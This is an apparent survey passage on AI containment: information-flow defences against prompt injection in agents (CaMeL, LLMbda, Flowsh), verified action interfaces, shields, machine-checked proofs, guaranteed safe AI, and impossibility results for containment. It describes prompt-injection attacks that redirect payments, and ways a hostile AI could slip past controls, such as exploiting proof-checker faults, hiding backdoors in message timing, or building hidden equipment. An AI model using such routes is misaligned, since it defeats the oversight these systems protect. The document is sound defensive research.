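Multi-CaMeL sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels. On average, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so the attacks were probably too weak to seriously test current models. Multi-CaMeL lowered GPT-5.5's task completion further, from 73.2% to 66.0%, but did not change Fable 5's.

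### Newer flow-control systems

Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language, LLMbda, in which every value carries a label. They proved that untrusted data cannot change the probability of any result that is supposed to be independent of it, except by affecting whether the program finishes. The proof checker Lean has verified their proof, which covers every program in the language, including code that a model writes while the agent is running. A similar theorem for FIDES, an earlier flow-control system, covers only one fixed agent design.

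An LLMbda program can mark untrusted data as trusted, an operation called endorsement. Endorsement weakens the protection against untrusted data but leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact. It also lets the agent complete tasks that require acting on a file it has read. On the banking tasks, an LLMbda agent called Randori completed roughly twice as many runs as CaMeL with its policies enabled, and only 2 of 1,296 attacks succeeded.

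Attack figures like these can make flow rules look more important than they are. Garby and colleagues examined all 144 combinations of banking task and attack, and only 47 tested the flow rules. In the other 97, a plan for the user's task would not include the tool call the attacker needed, so planning in advance was normally enough to stop the attack.

Other systems check the agent's code before running it. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) presents Tacit, which requires the code to pass a compiler that tracks what each part is allowed to use. All access to files, processes and the network goes through one library. Garby and colleagues report that one of 1,926 attack trials succeeded against it. TypeGuard, a similar system, completed 15 of AgentDojo's 21 Slack tasks without its policies and 8 with them. CaMeL completed 7 under the same conditions.

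The choice of policy can matter as much as the system that enforces it. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) used one enforcement system, FORGE, to compare two policies on AgentDojo. Agents completed 33.2% of ordinary tasks under the rules from FIDES and 62.5% under a policy based on where data came from. Attacks succeeded less than 1% of the time under either policy. With only AgentDojo's built-in defence, agents completed 83.7% of tasks, but 14.1% of attacks succeeded.

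*APPA* (2026) keeps its labels strict, but when the rules block an action, it automatically searches for a permitted way to continue the task. Several harmless-looking messages could together reveal a secret, so a company also has to consider what an agent has disclosed in earlier tasks. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes GAAP, a system that records disclosures across tasks.

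### Treating the AI as a source of arbitrary actions

Moon and Varshney prove their universal guarantee with a method called containment verification, which doesn't depend on where an action came from or why the model chose it. They work in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in proof checker, and represent the AI as a procedure with no code inside. They specify the type of value the procedure returns but not how it chooses one, so the proof has to cover every possible choice. The same proof therefore applies to a model that makes a mistake, obeys an attacker or is trying to escape.

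The boundary policy is a rule, Π(*s*, *a*, *e*, *s*′), that every step must satisfy. Here *s* is the state of the software before the step, *a* is the action the AI requests, *e* is the resulting event, and *s*′ is the state afterwards. For example, the rule might be that if *e* reads a file, the file must be inside the project folder. The AI can still ask to read a file outside the folder, such as the payroll, but the software rejects the request and produces an event with no effect, which satisfies the rule.

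The proof compares two descriptions of the software. The first, *M*, is a simple model of safe behaviour. The second, *I*, describes how the software actually operates. Each has its own version of the policy, Πᴍ and Πɪ. Moon and Varshney first have to show that *M* always obeys Πᴍ, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses. They then have to show that *I* refines *M*, which means that three conditions hold:

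- R1: the starting states of *M* and *I* correspond.
- R2: whenever the two are in corresponding states and *I* takes a step, *M* can take a step with the same action, and the resulting events and states also correspond.
- R3: whenever two steps match in this way and the step in *M* satisfies Πᴍ, the step in *I* satisfies Πɪ.

The theorem states that every step of *I* then satisfies Πɪ, whatever AI is choosing the actions.

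This holds because *M* can reproduce the exact actions of any run of *I*, whichever AI is acting. By R1, *M* can start in a state corresponding to the initial state of *I*. By R2, *M* can match the first step of *I* and end in a corresponding state, so it can match the second step, and so on. *M* is safe for every sequence of actions, so each step of its run satisfies Πᴍ. By R3, each step of *I* therefore satisfies Πɪ.

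The theorem concerns events in a description of the software. To apply it to the real world, Moon and Varshney also assume that each effect the agent can have outside the software corresponds to one of those events. If so, each of those effects obeys the policy.

### The PocketFlow test

The argument is short because most of the work is in showing that a particular program meets the conditions. Moon and Varshney did this for PocketFlow, an agent framework of about 100 lines whose interface has four kinds of action. Under the policy, the agent could read files only inside its workspace, call only allowlisted tools, and take at most a fixed number of steps.

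AI models wrote the specifications and proofs, and Dafny checked them. The step that wrote the safety rules had no access to the program, because a model that can see the program might write a specification that merely describes what the program already does. Moon and Varshney also damaged the proofs to check that Dafny would reject the damaged versions.

Four runs used two agent programs, one that read files and one that retrieved documents to answer questions. Dafny accepted all the final proofs and took 1.2 to 2.5 seconds to check each path through a program. Each run used 1.6 million to 3.4 million tokens. When the verified code was translated into Python and tested with a mixture of permitted and forbidden actions, it recorded only permitted events.

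This shows that the method works on a small framework. Moon and Varshney did not measure how many tasks an agent could complete within such an interface. Larger frameworks may have dozens of kinds of action, and each one adds cases to the proof.

### A command shell in the interface

Programming agents usually have access to a shell, which runs any command they type. A policy that permits the action "run this command" restricts very little. Moon and Varshney acknowledge that the guarantee then depends entirely on the shell. Reading a command before it runs is an unreliable check, because one short line can start a script that opens hundreds of files and contacts several websites.

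Flowsh, a Microsoft system by Kim and colleagues, checks what a command does instead of predicting it. It runs each command in a sandbox, records the files the command opens and the sites it contacts, and combines their labels. It holds file changes in a temporary layer until the command finishes, then applies them only if they satisfy the policy. It checks network requests before sending them because it can't undo them.

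Kim and colleagues compared Flowsh with three ordinary sandboxes on 17 office tasks and the 89 shell tasks in Terminal-Bench. They assumed an attacker who took complete control of the model's output as soon as the model read a hidden instruction. The results below are for GPT-6.2 Sol working without human approval.

| Protection | Office tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Shell tasks completed |
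|---|---|---|---|
| Lax sandbox | 94.1% | 100% | 77.9% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 7.7% | 64.8% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0% | 2.2% |
| Flowsh | 58.8% | 0% | 61.8% |

Flowsh and the strict sandbox both stopped every attack, but Flowsh completed far more shell tasks. When an approver who never made mistakes could allow blocked actions, Flowsh completed 88.2% of the office tasks and 67.8% of the shell tasks. Completed tasks took 17–34% longer than in the lax sandbox.

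On office tasks without approval, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but only 6 of the 27 that combined untrusted and confidential data. The billing repair would be in the second group if the agent used real customer records. Flowsh also has no proof that its monitoring is complete, so its guarantee is still empirical.

### Effects that bypass the interface

A fault in Python or the operating system could let the agent bypass the verified interface, so Moon and Varshney recommend running the verified software inside a sandbox. With an ordinary sandbox, nobody has proved that the interface is the agent's only way out, so the protection is only as certain as the sandbox.

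A formally verified isolation kernel would strengthen this part. The main precedent is seL4, whose proof has a similar form because it holds whatever the programs running on the kernel try to do. Verifying seL4 took 20 person-years, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026). The proof still assumes that the hardware and some low-level code work correctly. A verified kernel also can't detect whether the company has given a program more access than it needs.

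### Policies that say nothing, and permitted lies

A proof can succeed because its policy has nothing to check, as happened in Moon and Varshney's test of the document-retrieval program. Their template had a place to record tool calls but none for the documents the agent read. When the model writing the specification could see the program, it left the record of tool calls empty. The rule that every recorded call must be on the allowlist was then true because there were no recorded calls. The proof passed every check but placed no limit on which documents the agent could read.

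When the model did not have access to the program, it treated reading a document as a kind of tool call, so the rule did apply. Moon and Varshney propose another automatic check, which would confirm that each rule applies to something that can happen. This would catch a rule that never applies, but not a badly chosen one. If the company puts the wrong folder in the policy, the software will enforce the policy as written and protect the wrong folder.

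An action can also satisfy a good policy and still be harmful because of its content. Both successful attacks on Randori were of this kind. The user had asked the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents with a different payment request. Debenedetti and colleagues encountered the same attack and considered it outside the threats CaMeL was meant to stop. A flow rule that forbids all payments based on untrusted files also forbids the one the user wanted. Similarly, a policy about actions that allows the billing agent to send its manager a report will also allow a report that falsely says the double charges have stopped.

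### A narrow interface for the billing agent

The company could replace the shell with five actions:

| Action | What the policy allows |
|---|---|
| Read a file | Only files in the billing program's folder |
| Edit a file | Only the program's code, not its tests or settings |
| Get a library | Only approved versions, from a copy the company keeps |
| Run the tests | Only the company's test suite, with invented customer records and no network |
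| Submit a fix | Only to a queue, from which a person can publish it |

The stored copy of the libraries prevents a small information leak. If the agent could choose among 1,024 approved versions on an outside website, each download request could send 10 bits to whoever ran the site.

With these actions, the agent can find and repair an ordinary fault in the code. It can't do any of the following:

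- use a library that nobody has approved
- investigate a fault that appears only in real customer records
- run a debugger or search the server's logs
- look up an error message online
- change the structure of the billing database
- refund customers who have already paid twice
- publish an urgent fix when nobody is available to approve it

The company can recover some of these abilities by adding narrow actions. For example, an action that returns only the number of double charges in a given month would let the agent confirm the fault without seeing any customer's record. But someone has to anticipate the need for each new action, and each one requires more proof.

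Running the tests is the riskiest of the five actions because the tests run code that the agent has just edited, which lets the agent run almost anything, much as it could with a shell. The proof can guarantee that the agent starts only the approved test suite, but the sandbox has to contain whatever the code then does.

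## Certifying the AI system or its output

A narrow interface controls how the billing agent's repair leaves the sandbox, but doesn't ensure that the repair is good. Certification means backing a claim about an AI system or its output with a proof or a probability bound. People have tried to certify the trained network, the programs and plans it writes, and its effects on the world. For the billing repair, that could mean proving that the model never writes a backdoor, that this repair charges each customer once, or that publishing the repair will harm nobody.

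All of these methods need a specification. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities in AI safety, distinguishes verification, which means checking whether a system meets its specification, from validation, which means checking whether the specification and the finished system meet people's needs. A mathematical proof can only provide verification.

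### Trained networks

Once training ends, a neural network is a fixed formula, so it is possible to prove theorems about it. Verifiers most often try to prove local robustness, which means that small changes to a particular input never change the network's answer. If *f*(*x*) is the answer for input *x*, the verifier tries to show that

*f*(*x*′) = *f*(*x*) whenever |*x*′ᵢ − *x*ᵢ| ≤ ε for every *i*

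For example, it might prove that a classifier still recognises a certain photograph of a stop sign after any change of up to 1% in the brightness of each pixel.

Nobody could test every such change, so many verifiers calculate the range of values that each part of the network can take. Suppose a tiny fraud detector flags a refund whenever its score *s* is above zero. It has two internal units, *a* = max(0, *x*) and *b* = max(0, *x*), and *s* = 2*a* − *b*. If the input *x* is between 1 and 2.5, then so are *a* and *b*, and the calculation shows only that *s* is at least 2 × 1 − 2.5 = −0.5. In this range *s* equals *x*, so it is never below 1, but the calculation misses this because it treats *a* and *b* as independent. Splitting the range at 1.75 and repeating the calculation for each half gives lower bounds of 0.25 and 1, which proves that the detector flags every refund in the range.

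Larger networks may need an enormous number of splits. Each unit of this kind is either on or off, so 300 of them have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Verifiers can rule out many combinations at once, but the work can still grow exponentially with the number of units. In *Reluplex*, Katz and colleagues (2017) proved properties of networks designed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding. Each network had 300 such units and about 13,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Later verifiers have handled some image classifiers with millions of parameters, usually for very small changes to the input.

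Language models are far larger than the aircraft networks. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, dismisses verifying one because even a small model, with a few billion parameters, is far beyond what the tools can usefully handle. A model with three billion parameters has more than 200,000 times as many as one of the aircraft networks, and the leading open-weight models have hundreds of billions or more.

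Even with a much faster verifier, someone would still have to specify what to prove. Local robustness does not establish that the original answer was right. It also does not cover attacks that add whole sentences to a language model's input, such as instructions hidden in a library's release notes. Proving that the model never writes a backdoor would require a formula that distinguishes backdoors from ordinary code in any program the model might write, and nobody has one.

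### Shields around a controller

Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, approach the problem as engineers of critical systems, which typically must fail less than once in a billion demands. Demonstrating this by testing alone, with 95% confidence, would take about three billion trials without a failure, so engineers also rely on a near-complete understanding of how the system works. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such an understanding infeasible for systems built by machine learning, and prefer to surround the AI with guards, which are simpler components that engineers can show to be reliable.

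In robots and other control systems, a guard called a shield checks each action the AI proposes and replaces it if it is unsafe. The designers first find a set *W* of safe states in which at least one available action is certain to keep the system in *W*. The shield allows the AI's action if every possible result is in *W*, and otherwise substitutes an action that is certain to keep the system there. A system that starts in *W* therefore never leaves it, whatever the AI proposes.

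Consider a warehouse robot with a clear view for *d* metres ahead and brakes that slow it by *B* metres per second every second. Ignoring reaction time, it can stop within that distance if its speed *v* satisfies

*v*² ≤ 2*Bd*

With *d* = 4 and *B* = 2, the shield can allow speeds up to 4 metres per second. If the floor might be wet and *B* might be only 1, the limit falls to about 2.8 metres per second. A long straight run then takes 41% longer, even when the floor is dry. The designers could recover the lost speed by adding a moisture sensor, but the guarantee would then depend on the sensor.

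A shield's effect on capability therefore depends on how pessimistic its model is and how often the AI would otherwise choose an unsafe action. Flowsh, which checks the effects of shell commands, works similarly, but it blocks a forbidden effect without substituting another. When nobody could approve exceptions, agents completed over a third fewer office tasks than in a lax sandbox.

Some guards need AI themselves. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a self-driving car, whose guard must locate the other vehicles. They suggest combining different kinds of detector and limiting the conditions in which each has to work. If two detectors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000 and their failures are independent, both will miss only one pedestrian in a million, but fog could easily make them fail together.

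### Why a checked proof needs no trust in its author

Certifying one program is much easier than certifying the model that wrote it. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, explains that proof assistants such as Lean and Rocq let people write a specification for code and then prove that the code always meets it, even in cases nobody thought to test. The proof is a series of small steps, each of which must follow from fixed rules. A short program called the kernel (unrelated to an operating system's kernel) checks every step and rejects the proof if any fails.

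A computer-checked proof can be trusted even if its author is careless or hostile. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote such a proof of the theorem in 11 days, with 13 million lines and 29,500 intermediate results. No person could read all of it, but the theorem fits on one line, and anyone who understands that line and trusts Lean's kernel to check the proof can accept the result without trusting Claude.

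In the discussion of Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, computer scientist Steve Omohundro proposes applying the same principle to dangerous AI systems. An untrusted AI would submit its designs or actions with proofs that they meet stated goals. A trusted system would check each proof, using little computation, and reject anything that failed. The AI could then give a much longer answer than the few bits permitted to a boxed oracle, because a long program is no harder to trust than a short one if the proof covers everything that matters.

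The checker is still part of the trusted base. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, reports that when a new Lean proof appears, people now discuss whether a language model could have exploited a fault in the kernel to get a false proof accepted. They increasingly use a separate tool, comparator, to validate Lean proofs. This precaution is more important if the AI writing the proof is hostile, because it would deliberately look for such a fault.

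### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. They started from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that tests libraries by feeding them many malformed inputs. Each test is a program that runs part of a library on whatever data it receives. Claude had to prove that the program would not fail on any input up to a certain size, whereas ordinary fuzzing can try only some of those inputs.

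EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) describes the limits of the guarantee, and OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, adds some of the risks that remain:

| | Covered by the proofs | Not covered |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The program exits normally, with no crash, memory error or failed assertion | Wrong results that no assertion checks |
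| Code | 239 entry points used by the tests | Other ways of using the libraries |
| Input | Anything under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| Execution | One thread, a fixed amount of memory, and all code built into one file | Several threads, or code loaded from other files while running |
| Machine | Mathematical models of a RISC-V processor and of Linux | Other processors, and hardware that misbehaves |

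An assertion is a check that a programmer writes into code, for example that a total is never negative. RISC-V is a processor design with a relatively simple instruction set.

The work took a few weeks. *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) gives the total length in its headline. OpenNET reports about 600,000 lines of proof for a compiled program of 18,000 instructions, or roughly 33 lines per instruction. Claude also found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One, in the widely used library libexpat, was a buffer overflow, a fault that lets data spill into neighbouring memory.

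For some targets, the proof applies only to a version that Claude repaired, so a company that installs the original gets no guarantee. Claude could not prove some other targets. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is publishing the specifications for the unproved targets, along with the proofs for targets that needed no changes.

Suppose the billing agent needs one of the 123 libraries. The proof would rule out many of the memory faults that attackers exploit, at least for the covered functions on the modelled machine. It would not rule out a backdoor, because a program can copy customer records to a stranger and then exit normally. Most company servers do not use RISC-V processors, so the company would have to recompile the library, and the proof would not cover the new version.

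Proving properties of compiled code removes the need to trust the compiler, but each type of processor requires separate work. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, reports progress on x86, which is far more common than RISC-V but harder to model. Leip's team proved how a Linux process behaves while running one complete x86 program, including the standard C library built into it. They believe this is the first published proof of its kind.

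### From not crashing to working correctly

Other projects have proved more than the absence of crashes. Kohli and Chaudhuri (2026), in *Formal Verification of Signal’s Protocol with Gemini*, report that Google DeepMind's agents wrote over three million lines of Lean to verify the main cryptographic protections of the messaging app Signal, down to the machine instructions. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proof covers a test program for one-to-one messaging, not Signal's whole library.

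Anthropic's project also included an interpreter for part of the Python language, with a proof that it follows the rules of the standard version. OpenNET reports that the interpreter and the standard version gave the same result for 99.95% of more than 1.7 million randomly generated programs. The remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. Such a comparison is useful even after a proof because it can reveal where the written rules differ from what the standard version does.

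A specification can be precise and still allow a useless program. *who watches the watchers* discusses a compression library with a Lean proof that, for any data under 1 GB, compressing and then decompressing returns the original:

decompress(compress(*data*)) = *data*

A program that did nothing would also satisfy this equation, because it would return the data unchanged both times. The designers would need another theorem to prove that the compressed file follows the standard format, and they would have to measure how much smaller it is.

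In *The proof is in the spec*, Tolmach and Klaus (2026) think that choosing the specification and the model has become the bottleneck now that AI makes proofs easy to produce. They describe how the head of Claude Code had Claude translate a software kit into Lean, which led to 16 sets of bug fixes. Such a translation is a good way to find bugs, but it does not show that the kit is correct, because a proof about the translation applies to the original only if the two behave alike.

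Keles would like people to name the properties that have been verified instead of calling software "formally verified". A proof is harder to check than a bug report, which describes one failure that anyone can reproduce. A proof is a claim about every case, so one mistake in the definitions can undermine all of it. In the past, experts spent years on verified systems such as seL4, and other researchers reviewed and built on them. Keles guesses that AI has increased the amount of supposedly verified software a thousandfold, far more than those reviewers could read.

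### Guaranteed safe AI

Crash-free code can still do harm in the world. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose certifying an AI system's effects as well. Their approach has three parts:

- A world model, which describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect everything relevant to safety.
- A safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects.
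- A verifier, which produces evidence anyone can audit that the AI meets the specification in the world model.

The result can be a proof that the system always meets the specification, or an upper limit on the probability that it does not. If neither is possible, the verifier can estimate such a limit, provided that the estimate converges on a valid one as the computer does more work. In its simplest form, the limit is

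*P*(the AI violates the specification | world model *w*) ≤ δ

where δ is the highest risk that society will accept. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have people set it through collective deliberation.

The designers may be unsure which world model is right. Suppose they are 90% confident in a model where the billing repair double-charges one customer in a million, and give 10% to another where it double-charges one in 1,000. The average risk is

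0.9 × 0.000001 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001

or about one in 10,000. If they cannot put sensible probabilities on the models, they have to use the worst case, which is one in 1,000.

Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that both models are wrong. If that has probability *q*, the total risk could be as high as δ + *q*. A proof with δ at one in a million gives little assurance if there is a 1% chance that the model has left out something important. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore require the world model to cover every relevant future effect and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. This caution will rule out some safe actions, as with the warehouse robot.

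Dalrymple and colleagues argue for accepting this burden mainly because testing cannot provide enough confidence. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. Test results can also become outdated as the world adapts to the system. For example, a self-driving car with a good record may have more accidents once human drivers get used to it and drive more aggressively around it. Dalrymple and colleagues compare AI with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better engineering theory later cut the failure rate to under 0.4% per decade.

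The comparison supports the use of theory, but a bridge is much easier to specify. It has to stay up under a known range of loads, and those loads aren't chosen to exploit errors in the engineers' calculations. Bloomfield and Rushby call guaranteed safe AI speculative. Their guards also depend on well-defined safety requirements, but these can be much narrower, such as keeping a certain distance from other vehicles.

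Dalrymple has also led a practical attempt to develop the approach, the Safeguarded AI programme, which Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) launched in 2024 with £59 million. Under the original plan, AI would help experts build world models and specifications, which a "gatekeeper" would use to check another AI's decisions in a particular field, such as balancing an electricity grid. Grids are a good candidate because engineers already have detailed models of them and clear limits on voltage and frequency.

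### The dispute over provably safe systems

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, make the most ambitious case for proof. An AI much cleverer than people might find a way around safeguards based on testing or training, but it could not do something mathematically impossible. They therefore want computers and other critical equipment to run only software that comes with a proof that it complies with human rules. They expected AI to make such proofs easy to produce, and to help turn what neural networks have learned into ordinary code that people can verify.

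Dickson objects that a proof is about symbols and applies to a physical system only as far as they describe it accurately. Physics, chemistry and biology are far from having a complete set of formal rules. Harm is also hard to define, especially for threats such as a dangerous piece of DNA, whose effects depend on details of the human body that nobody can model fully.

Omohundro replies that physicists do have a complete theory of everyday phenomena. It combines the Standard Model of particle physics with general relativity and holds at energies up to about 10¹¹ electronvolts. Chemical bonds involve less than 10 electronvolts, well within that range. Engineers have formal models for fluids, materials and machines, and some are already translating these models into Lean.

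One commenter answers that the basic laws are of little practical help. A well-educated person who knew only quantum field theory could not predict in detail how water freezes under pressure. Engineers use measurements and different approximations for each problem, and they overbuild to suppress effects they can't model. Another commenter believes that an unlimited computer could calculate water's freezing point from the Standard Model, but still probably agrees with the sceptics about formal verification. The sceptics seem right, since a verifier needs a model it can compute with in practice.

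Specifying harm may be even harder. The same discussion gives the example of a program that sends ordinary requests over the internet. A programmer can prove that the program never runs two motors in opposite directions, but proving that it never sets off an unknown bug in someone else's database server would require a description of every server it might contact, including all their bugs. Forbidding the program to affect anything outside itself would be safe but would make it useless.

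Omohundro answers by proposing to verify the systems an AI might attack. If there is a proof that no sequence of requests can corrupt a database server, nobody needs to predict which requests the AI will send. Omohundro says the aim is to protect infrastructure from AI attacks, not to prove that a brain-like AI always behaves safely. This is a strong reply for software that people can rebuild, but it doesn't extend to the human body, which nobody can redesign to come with a proof. Many older systems would also stay vulnerable during the transition, which Omohundro expects to be dangerous.

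An AI could also work outside the protected infrastructure, for example by building its own equipment in a hidden place. Omohundro concedes that this problem could be huge. The proposed solution would put all AI systems on a single verified infrastructure and use networks of sensors that provably report only certain kinds of activity. That would require new technology and worldwide cooperation, and Omohundro admits to not yet understanding the dynamics very well.

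Recent results support Omohundro's view of how difficult proofs would be to write. He cited experts who expected AI to prove theorems as well as a human PhD by 2026. The proofs of Fermat's Last Theorem and the 123 libraries show that writing long proofs is no longer the main obstacle. But those successes are in mathematics and computing, where proofs are about formal objects or things engineers designed to behave like them. A processor's makers, for example, try to ensure that it follows its instruction set exactly. Living cells and financial markets are not designed to behave this way, so Dickson's objections apply to them as much as before.

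### What part of the billing repair can be certified

The company could certify the core of the billing program, which turns orders into charges. The specification might require that, for every completed order *o*,

- exactly one charge refers to *o*, and
- the amount of that charge equals the total of *o*.

The rule has to require "exactly one" charge, because a program that charged nobody would satisfy "at most one". Somebody also has to decide how the rule should treat instalments, cancelled orders and partial refunds. If the staff disagree about these cases, they need to settle them before anyone can prove that the program follows the rule.

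Even this specification depends on the outside world. Suppose the program asks a card processor for $40 and the connection fails before a reply arrives. If the program tries again, the customer may pay twice, and if it gives up, the customer may not pay at all. Programmers usually put the same reference number on both requests so that the processor can ignore the second. The agent can prove that its repair always reuses the number, but the company still has to assume that the processor ignores duplicates. If it doesn't, a correct proof will not stop the double charges.

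Certification could also make a backdoor much harder to hide. A rule that covers only charges would allow the program to also send customer records elsewhere. If the specification defines every file the program may write and every message it may send for each possible input, an extra message would violate it. The agent could still hide a backdoor in something the specification leaves out, such as message timing. Writing a specification this complete for an old program with hundreds of features could take longer than the repair.

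The agent should not write the specification alone, since it could choose one that its faulty repair satisfies. The company could approve the specification first, then let the agent write the repair and its proof, and finally run the checker on a machine that the agent cannot alter. Staff would have to read a few pages of rules and assumptions, but not the proof. They also would not have to read the code to check the properties that the proof covers.

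This only works if the task has a clear standard of success, somebody has modelled the environment, and the tools can handle the way the program is built. A billing program that runs several threads, loads shared libraries and relies on a large database would exceed several of the limits of the October proofs. The company might have to move the charging code into a small separate program first. Any later change to that program would need a new proof, although AI has made this much cheaper.

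Other parts of the job have no such standard. The agent may have to decide whether to refund or credit customers who paid twice, or write them a letter explaining what happened. It can prove that the letter contains the right amount, but not that customers will find the explanation clear or fair.

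## What theory says no containment method can guarantee

Certification works on one program at a time. No checker can correctly determine, for every program an agent might submit, whether running it would do harm. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) proved this in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* and concluded that total containment of a superintelligent AI is impossible in principle.

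### The halting problem and the harm-checker

The proof builds on the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops or runs forever. If a program stops, waiting long enough will reveal this, but no amount of waiting can show that it will never stop. Even a machine with five internal states can run for 47,176,870 steps before it stops.

Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose someone had a program that could, called Halts. A programmer could then write another program that runs Halts on its own code, loops forever if Halts predicts that it will stop, and stops if Halts predicts that it will loop, so the prediction would be wrong in both cases.

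Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to harm as follows:

1. Suppose that a function Harm(*R*, *D*) always finishes, and always says correctly whether running program *R* on input *D* will harm people.
2. Take any program *T* and input *I*. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that first runs *T* on *I* in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm does harm if *T* stops. If *T* never stops, HaltHarm never reaches its second step.
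4. Asking Harm about HaltHarm would therefore reveal whether *T* stops. This works for every *T* and *I*, so Harm would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

The proof is sound, and the same reasoning applies to many properties besides harm. Rice's theorem, from 1953, shows that no algorithm can correctly answer a yes-or-no question about behaviour for every program, if the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

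Alfonseca and colleagues extend the argument from programs to AI by assuming that a superintelligent machine could run any program and that at least one of the actions open to it would harm people. They also define containment strictly, as a control strategy that blocks the machine when it would do harm and allows it to act otherwise.

### Testing the premises

By that definition, a locked box that never lets the AI do anything is not containment, because it also blocks harmless actions. The theorem is therefore about perfect prediction, and many barriers don't predict anything. Suppose an agent runs HaltHarm behind a narrow action interface. If *T* stops and the program requests the harmful action, the interface refuses the request, so nobody needs to know in advance whether *T* will stop. The interface would not prevent harm done through permitted actions.

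The proof also concerns a checker that works for all programs, while people usually want to check a single program. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from a Cambridge research centre on extreme risks, compares this to mathematics, where no procedure can prove or disprove every statement but people can still prove Pythagoras' theorem. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which considers powerful AI systems uncontainable, notes that the proof covers only arbitrary programs.

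Alfonseca and colleagues anticipated this objection, which is why they assume that a superintelligence can run any program. They think the restricted programs people can formally verify would be useless against problems such as epidemics and poverty. CSER replies that these problems are not arbitrary either, and that designers could build a system that surpasses people at everything they do without letting it run arbitrary programs.

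CSER seems right that the theorem doesn't make safe AI impossible. But its advice is easier to apply to an oracle than to a programming agent, whose job is to write and run new programs. The limits on general checkers still matter in practice because the company cannot choose in advance which programs its billing agent will submit, and an attacker may have influenced some of them.

Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Impossibility Results in AI*, list "uncontainability" as proven, but conclude that such results rule out only 100% guarantees. Alfonseca and colleagues likewise accept that an approximate checker could have any error rate above zero, however small. They don't discuss which errors it would make, which matters because designers can make a checker err only by refusing.

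### A checker that refuses what it cannot clear

A sound checker never clears a harmful program, but it can be incomplete, which means it also blocks some harmless programs and the work they would have done.

Suppose programs take no input and the only forbidden act is running SEND, an instruction that sends customer records out of the company. A strict checker clears a program only if SEND appears nowhere in its code. A more generous checker also clears a program if it finishes a sandboxed trial run within 1,000 steps without reaching SEND.

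| Program | Harmful? | Strict checker | With a trial run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add up January's charges | No | Cleared | Cleared |
| SEND if 2 + 2 = 5, then stop | No | Refused | Cleared |
| Count to a million, then SEND if 2 + 2 = 5 | No | Refused | Refused |
| Count to a million, then SEND | Yes | Refused | Refused |
| Look for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and SEND if there is one | Nobody knows | Refused | Refused |

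Both checkers are sound. A longer trial would let the second one clear the third program, but no trial could clear the last. The example comes from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026). The last program is harmless exactly if Goldbach's conjecture, a famous open problem, is true. A million-step run tested every even number up to 2,000,004 without finding an exception, but this doesn't rule out a larger one.

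Pérez-Acle tested a rule like the strict one on every possible machine of a few very small sizes. The rule refused 28.1% of the harmless machines with three internal states and 52.7% of those with five. An exact check is possible for machines this small, so the rule refused them only because it is crude. More careful sound methods reached a verdict on 98.2% of 483,641 very short programs and made no mistakes.

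Better methods can reduce the loss but never eliminate it. Pérez-Acle proved that for any sound checker *n* bits long, there is a harmless program of roughly *n* bits that the checker will never clear. Pérez-Acle also wrote such programs, each about 1,000 to 1,400 characters long, for four simple checkers. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion by measuring the complexity of the cases, and recommends moving towards proof-based verification.

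Programs that are hard to check are rare unless somebody writes them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which about 1.6% broke the safety rule, and a trial run of 128 steps caught every known violation. This is reassuring about honest mistakes, but much less so about a hostile agent, which would choose its programs with the checker in mind.

A time limit makes the question answerable for every program, since the checker can run the program until the limit and watch. But with a limit of *T* steps, a checker that is always right needs close to *T* steps for at least some programs. In the worst case, reading a program in advance is no faster than running it in a sandbox that blocks SEND. Real computers have finite memory, which also makes the question answerable in theory, but one kilobyte has 2⁸¹⁹² possible states, a number 2,467 digits long.

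Existing systems make these compromises. The Linux kernel's eBPF verifier accepts only kernel extensions it can prove safe, so it rejects some safe ones. The cryptocurrency network Ethereum limits the computation each transaction can use.

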